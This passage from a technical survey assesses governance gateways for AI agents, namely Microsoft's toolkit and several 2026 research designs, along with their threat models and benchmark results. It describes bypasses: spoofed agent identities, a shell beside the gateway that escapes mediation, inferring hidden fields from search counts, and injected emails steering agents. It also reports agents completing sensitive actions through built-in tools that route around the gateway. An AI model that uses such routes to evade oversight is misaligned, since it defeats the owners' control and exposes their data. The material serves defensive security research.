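Microsoft credits outsiders by name for several entries in these documents. Periculo, which examined the toolkit from an attacker's point of view, identified the missing policy files, the misleading "governed" status, and the use of permissive mode in production. It also found that a tool registered under an unexpected name escapes rules that refer to tools by name. Microsoft recommends strict mode because, as with OpenClaw's settings tool, an allowlist catches cases that a denylist misses. Microsoft also suggests matching names by pattern, which is weaker.

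Mojar AI pointed out the gap in tracking documents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, identified a problem with credentials. An agent that receives a token for the company's email for one task may still hold it during the next, unrelated task. Anyone who takes over the agent during the second task can also access the mailbox. The toolkit does not observe or revoke such credentials, so Microsoft recommends ones that expire quickly.

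The documents omit some outside findings. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review that recommends trying the software before committing to it, cites an independent analysis that lists 15 ways to bypass the toolkit. The review also found no published account of a production deployment and notes that one person wrote much of the code.

A more serious report, flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989*, examined one snapshot of the code in all five languages. In each, the request path accepted the agent's claimed name without verifying it, and the rules, rate limits and audit log all relied on that name. The toolkit had functions for checking identities, but the production code never called them. In the .NET version, if the operator had not set up authentication, every agent appeared under one shared anonymous name.

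If the report is right, an agent could avoid its rate limit by changing its name, and another agent could be blamed for its actions. The code would have included the threat model's main defence against spoofing without applying it to the requests it was supposed to protect. flyingpenguin's author promotes a competing gateway, but the report cites specific functions and lines, so others can check its findings.

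Version 4.0.0, released on 1 June 2026, closed several authorisation bypasses and required agents to prove they hold the right key when contacting the toolkit's registry. The release notes do not link these fixes to flyingpenguin's report, so an operator should test whether the installed version still accepts a false name.

### The 26.67% comparison

Microsoft's best-known evidence for the toolkit is a comparison with safety instructions in a prompt. In the April post, the company reported that an internal test found a violation rate of 26.67% with prompt instructions alone and zero with the toolkit. It summarised the first figure as more than one in four attacks succeeding. Microsoft's *Benchmark* explains where these numbers come from.

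The test has 60 prompts in four groups of 15: openly harmful commands, such as deleting a database table; attempts to override the instructions; harmful requests made under a pretext, such as a false claim to be an administrator; and legitimate requests. Prompt instructions failed to stop 12 of the 45 harmful requests (26.67%). The toolkit stopped all 45, and neither approach blocked a legitimate request.

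The weakness is that the baseline apparently did not use a language model. The documentation says that it "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt" and gives an average response time of 0.02 milliseconds, far too fast for a real model to write a refusal. It also says the baseline catches about 80% of the direct commands and 30% of the attempts to override instructions, which would mean 13 or 14 failures in these two groups alone, more than the 12 reported for all three. The figure therefore reflects how Microsoft wrote the simulation and can't show how often a current model would obey such requests.

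The toolkit scored perfectly because its policy permitted only database read queries and files in one folder, and the harmful prompts mostly asked for something else. The result confirms that a rule against deletion blocks deletions, which is worth testing but does not need a comparison. The documentation describes no cases of the kinds that Microsoft's limitations page warns about, in which the harmful instruction arrives through an email or a tool's result, or two permitted actions combine to leak data.

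The 15 legitimate requests are also too few to show that the rules rarely block requests they should allow. None was wrongly blocked, but if the requests were a random sample, the true rate of wrongful blocking could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence, while Microsoft's target is below 5%.

The README of Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the introductory page of its code repository, repeats the two percentages without these qualifications. One version attributed the zero to "kernel-level enforcement", which Microsoft later changed to "application-layer enforcement". The earlier wording could have led readers to expect protection against code that attacks the toolkit itself, but the limitations page states that the toolkit does not provide isolation by the operating system.

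Microsoft concluded from the test that operators should not treat instructions to a model as a security boundary. That is correct, but David C's explanation of why models can't reliably separate instructions from data supports it much better than the test's 26.67% result.

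## Research gateways that treat the agent as the attacker

Microsoft's toolkit has no isolation from the operating system, so code that takes over an agent may also be able to take over the checks on it. Several research designs from 2026 assume that the agent will misbehave and put the checks where it cannot reach them.

### A ceiling that the agent's policy cannot raise

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) begins with the mismatch between what an agent's login allows and what its job requires. An agent whose job is to summarise one project's issues often holds a credential that can read every project. Every read comes with a valid login, so the issue tracker can't separate the reads the job needs from the rest. A person with the same login would open a few records and choose what to copy elsewhere, but an agent can load every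 record within reach into its context, where an instruction hidden in one of them may steer its next call.

These gateways assume an attacker who can write the agent's task or plant text in something the agent reads. The attacker may try repeatedly, disguise requests, and piece together a secret over several steps. The agent may propose any call, and the guarantees are the same whether the call results from an attack, an error or an overeager agent. The attacker is assumed to be unable to change the policy, impersonate another registered agent, or reach the tools without going through the gateway.

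The researchers trust the platform that runs the agent, the gateway, the backend (the system behind a tool, such as an issue tracker) and the connectors, which translate each tool's requests and responses into actions, records and fields. They also trust the data policy owner, the person or team responsible for a data source, to decide correctly what agents may do with it.

A call passes through the gateway as follows:

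1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the model writes.
2. The connector translates the call, for example into "list issues" with a search condition and a maximum number of records.
3. The gateway looks for a rule in the owner's policy that permits the call, and refuses if there is none.
4. It applies the policy for this particular agent, which can refuse the call or hold it for a human decision. The agent's policy cannot permit anything that the owner's policy does not.
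5. It narrows the request and sends it to the backend with a credential that the agent never sees.
6. It removes the records and fields that the policy withholds, masks patterns such as passwords in the remaining text, and only then passes the response to the model.

Suppose the owner's policy lets agents list issues and see the fields *F_S*. The policy for one agent restricts it to its own team's issues (condition *t*), to 100 records and to the fields *F_A*. If the agent asks for *n* records matching *q*, the gateway combines these into

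*q* ∧ *t*, at most min(*n*, 100) records, and the fields *F_S* ∩ *F_A*.

None of these operations can produce more than the owner allowed. In general, if *T*(*S*) is the set of exchanges possible under the owner's policy alone and *T*(*S*, *A*) the set possible when the agent's policy also applies, then

*T*(*S*, *A*) ⊆ *T*(*S*).

OpenClaw also applies operator roles only by intersection, so they cannot add permissions, but anyone with the shared token bypasses the roles. In Microsoft's toolkit, deleting the last entry in an allowlist permits every tool that is not forbidden. In this gateway, deleting an agent's policy raises the agent's permissions only to the owner's limit. An agent that could call without its identity would gain the same permissions, so the gateway must refuse calls when it cannot identify the caller.

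Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not matter, that an added restriction never enlarges what a permitted call can do, and that the agent's policy never exceeds the owner's. The proofs hold under five conditions, including complete mediation, refusal by default, and a requirement that a connector refuse a search if it cannot reliably combine the agent's condition with the policy's. The guarantee about secrets is narrower, because removing a field keeps its value out of that one response, but the model may still be able to infer it. Masking by pattern is only a best effort.

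The threat model excludes timing side channels, a compromised platform or gateway, malicious policy authors, supply-chain attacks, probing to discover the policy, and every path around the gateway. The design also can't correct a ceiling that the owner sets too high.

Meeting the conditions takes work because someone has to describe each tool's responses before the gateway can remove fields from them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output.

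### What the gateway stopped and what it cost

The researchers work at the data company Redpanda, which runs a production version of the design. They tested a simplified version on 71 tasks, using simulated copies of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, an IT request system. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran each task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and defence, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with no data-handling rules, agents with six rules in their prompt, and agents with both the rules and the gateway.

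| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did the task, as judged by a model | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
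| The agent did permitted work without a leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt mostly changed what the agents wrote in their answers. The protected data still reached the model nearly as often, and an injected instruction can then send it elsewhere. A second model reviewed the agent's answers, but by then the data had already reached the agent's model. With that reviewer, Sonnet still had a failure rate of 58.6%, and the reviews took 930 extra model calls.

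The table somewhat overstates the gateway's advantage because some scenarios contributed many similar tasks. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the gateway reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). They also found that the simulated backends mishandled the gateway's combined search conditions in 116 trials, sometimes running a broader search than the gateway specified. Excluding those trials changes the estimate only to 40.5 points, but the bug shows why the backend is on the list of trusted parts.

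Part of the drop in completed tasks was intended, because the policy was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the judge counted all twelve as failures. On the 54 tasks where the gateway was supposed to narrow the exchange, agents completed 71.7%. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, too few to show how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work. The experiment also doesn't test approvals, because the released version can hold a call for approval but can't resume it.

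Four answers contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had guessed it from a person's name and the usual form of the company's addresses. In another trial, an agent searched on a hidden email field and read the number of matches: two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". These searches revealed much of an address, but every search was permitted and the automatic measure recorded no failure. Possible defences include rounding the counts or limiting how many such searches an agent may make, but the researchers tested neither.

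### A gateway on a host the agent cannot enter

Millstone and colleagues' gateway chooses its rules based on which agent is calling, while *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) chooses them based on which person last gave the agent a verified instruction. *aiAuthZ* assumes that the attacker can put any text into the model's context, including chat messages from other users, web pages and messages from other agents. The attacker can also replay captured messages, try to take over another user's session, and use the model to misuse tools that the user is allowed to use.

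Kodathala trusts the gateway's host, its master encryption key and the secret keys issued to users. The policy, the keys and the log are all on that host, for which the agent has no credentials. A request passes through these steps:

1. The user's software signs each message with the user's secret key. The signature covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the text, a random number and the time.
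2. The gateway checks the signature, rejects messages outside a time window (300 seconds by default), and rejects any random number it has seen before, so that a copied message is useless.
3. The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. The latest verified message becomes the active one for a limited time.
4. Each tool call must carry the identifier of the active message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and ignores whatever the model claims about who is asking.
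5. It checks whether that person's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable (such as file paths, web addresses and recipients), and whether the tool's rate limit allows another call.
6. It adds the decision to a log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, and returns permission or a refusal.

An unconfined shell on the same machine as OpenClaw can bypass the guard on OpenClaw's settings tool. Kodathala's gateway prevents this by running on a separate host, so the agent's host has no policy file for a shell to edit.

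Kodathala guarantees that a deceived model cannot exceed the verified user's authority "on every call routed through" the gateway. The guarantee does not include preventing deception or judging content. It also excludes an owner who orders something destructive, a model that invents a tool's result, a compromised gateway host, a series of permitted calls that together do harm, and an agent that keeps its own tools outside the gateway.

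Ordinary chat services don't sign messages with a key that the gateway issued. If the example owner used this design in the team chat, some component between the chat service and the gateway would have to sign for each colleague. Anyone who took over that component could send messages as the owner, so the component would be part of the trusted computing base.

### How much the identity check contributes

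Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos* and tried them on 15 models, five times each. An attack counted as attempted if the model made the dangerous call at least once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model got through.

The last result was certain in advance, because the gateway treated the attacker as a non-owner and the policy denied non-owners the tools that the attacks needed. Kodathala concedes this but argues that the value is that the outcome is the same whatever the model does.

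A comparison on nine cases shows what the signatures contribute. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the sender's identity blocked four, because the other five used tools that the owner legitimately needs, such as a shell. A gateway that can't identify the sender must allow such a tool to everybody or nobody. A version with delegated identity tokens and no rules on arguments blocked none. Kodathala wrote both reduced versions to imitate published systems, so the results measure the value of each component rather than the quality of those systems.

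Signatures didn't help in a banking test because the malicious instruction arrived in data that the agent read for its legitimate user, so the user and the attacker shared one identity. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, because their arguments broke its rules, mainly a list of permitted payees. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models. Neither model had carried out the complete attack even without a defence, so in this test the gateway would have given its owner little benefit while reducing the work completed.

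### Four more designs and their assumptions

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that turns a request to change data into a draft. A person has to approve the draft, unless the operator has allowed automatic execution for a limited time. The agent can't approve a draft with its own credentials alone.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a short-lived certificate that records what the user's current request justifies. If the user asks for a summary, the gateway hides the export tool, even though the agent's credential covers it. The certificate can only narrow the fixed permissions. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts but executed none. It also completed none of the 108 legitimate tasks without review, and only 36 reached a usable draft. In 24 of the unsafe cases,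 the model that wrote the certificate had left out or loosened a limit, such as the amount in a payment record.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* presents a gateway called IntentFlow, which compares each important argument with what the user asked for. This catches errors that a check of where arguments come from would miss. For example, if the user wants to write to a manager and the model picks the legal team's address from the company directory, the source is trustworthy but the address is wrong. The source check alone let through all 50 attacks of this kind, and IntentFlow let through none. On the main set of 200 attacks, 12.0% succeeded against IntentFlow, compared with 50.5% against the source check. In these tests, IntentFlow received correct descriptions of the user's intent and was told which documents contained injections and which arguments were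 important. When the researchers' software had to infer the important arguments for real connectors, it missed 25.9% of them.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts the gateway in the kernel of an experimental operating system, where a sandboxed agent cannot alter it. The gateway applies fixed rules and also asks a language model whether a call is dangerous, reading the probabilities of the two possible answers. In a test with 37 dangerous and 64 harmless calls, the full system caught 30 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked nine harmless ones. Without the model's judgement, it caught only ten dangerous calls. Most of the protection thus comes from a model reading text that an attacker may have shaped, which Hermes Agent's maintainers would call a heuristic. The kernel protects the model from tampering, but a cleverly worded call can still fool it.

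| Design | Assumptions | Threats covered | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPort | The gateway is the only enforcement point reachable from outside, and the agent cannot reach the databases directly | Stolen credentials, a compromised agent, injection, repeated requests, operator mistakes | A malicious administrator, general prompt safety |
| Governed MCP | The sandbox isolates agents correctly, and the model that judges calls is honest | The agent itself, injection, compromised MCP servers | Kernel exploits, timing races, tampered hardware, agents that collude through shared memory |
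| Intent certificates | Fixed permissions are correct, every call passes the gateway, nobody has compromised it, and tools declare their effects accurately | Malicious users, injection, misleading tool descriptions, floods of drafts, operator mistakes | Malicious server operators, dishonest adapters, direct attacks on the database |
| IntentFlow | Argument roles, the user's intent, source labels and address lists are correct | Injected documents, wrong values from trustworthy sources | A compromised gateway, attacks on the choice of tool, harmful text sent to a permitted recipient |

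All six designs depend on a gateway that nobody has compromised and that sees every relevant call. Almost all also depend on a correct policy, but the researchers handle that dependence differently. Zhu, Wang and colleagues count an operator who grants too much as a threat. Their drafts give some protection because a person still sees each change, but they do nothing about an agent that has permission to read too much. Zhu and Wang list operator mistakes among their adversaries but also assume that the fixed permissions are correct, so an operator can't tell whether the design covers an overbroad grant. It probably does when the user's request is narrow and the certificate records it accurately.

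The designs differ more on malicious tool servers. Son includes them, but only as a source of text that might mislead the agent. Millstone and colleagues distrust the text that tools return but trust the connectors and backends, and exclude supply-chain attacks. Kodathala mentions a real package, postmark-mcp, whose publisher released 15 clean versions and then added code that stole email. A gateway that checks only the agent's calls would approve each legitimate message and miss the theft, which happens inside the server after the call.

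The last major difference is how they handle changes between a check and the action. IntentFlow computes a hash of the approved call and compares it again just before running the tool, so nobody can change the arguments in the meantime. But the hash doesn't cover the resource the call refers to, so it still matches if the owner approves deleting a file and someone replaces that file before the gateway acts. OpenPort can optionally record the state of the resource when the agent proposes a change and refuse the change if the state differs at execution. Son excludes such races and notes that they can occur only when agents run several things at once.

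### The shell beside the gateway

Suppose the owner of the example assistant puts one of these gateways in front of the mailbox but leaves the assistant a shell with network access on the same computer. A stranger's email leads the model to propose a shell command. If the shell is one of the agent's built-in tools, the gateway never receives the call. The command can send messages through the owner's mail program, which already has a saved login. Keeping the mail password behind the gateway helps only if the computer has no other copy. The gateway's log would have no record of the command or the messages.

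An agent can bypass the gateway even without an attacker. Kodathala tested two agent systems with their built-in shell, file and web tools enabled alongside the gateway. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without using the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. It did so correctly on an OpenClaw installation, but it helps only if the owner runs it and acts on the result. The second puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway and gives it no access to the host's files. The agent then can't reach the owner's mail program or use a shell command to send data around the gateway. It still has to contact its model provider, so the owner must provide a route that leads only there. The third keeps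 all credentials on the gateway, which inserts them into a call only after approving it, so a shell outside the gateway has no passwords to use.

The owner might instead send the shell's commands through the gateway. The gateway then checks every call, so complete mediation formally holds, but it has to predict what each command will do, as Hermes Agent's approval gate does. Kodathala's default policy allows only the owner to use the shell, so it would allow a command that comes from a stranger's email while the assistant is working for the owner.

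Owners can check their own installation by listing every route from the agent to something of value, as Son did. In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths, but withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43. Of the other 16, ten were harmless and six reached real resources, including functions for fetching data and sending messages. Although the gateway was inside the kernel, it had openings much like the example assistant's shell, which Son found only by counting the paths.

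### What changes for the owner

Under OpenClaw's trusted operator boundary, a colleague on the owner's list who asks for last month's salary figures may get them. Kodathala's default policy denies non-owners the email, file and shell tools, so the request fails even if the colleague writes that the owner has agreed. Millstone and colleagues' gateway could let the owner give the team its own agent with a narrower policy. The gateway would remove everything about pay, but the agent could still see other information, such as which suppliers had sent invoices.

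Kodathala counts seven of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos* as failures of identity or authorisation, but there may be eight. Kodathala excludes the case in which Ash reset its mail setup, treating it as a destructive action by an authorised owner. According to Shapira and colleagues, the request came from a non-owner, which is the situation that signed messages are meant to handle.

These designs still depend on trusting the people who run the gateway and write its policy. That group is smaller than everyone with operator access, but a dishonest member can do as much damage as before. In a household or small team, one person is often the data owner, agent builder and administrator, so those roles are not actually separate.

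An owner who orders the assistant to delete the wrong mailbox gets no protection from Kodathala's gateway, because the owner has the right to delete it. OpenPort would at least produce a draft for approval first. Drafts protect less well against a deceived model, since the approver has to notice what is wrong. Suppose the supplier's email persuades the assistant to quote another customer's prices in its reply. The owner asked for a reply, and both the recipient and the mail tool are permitted, so an approver who checks the address but only skims the text would approve it. IntentFlow is also weak on content. The 24 attacks that succeeded against it changed email subjects, event descriptions or file contents.
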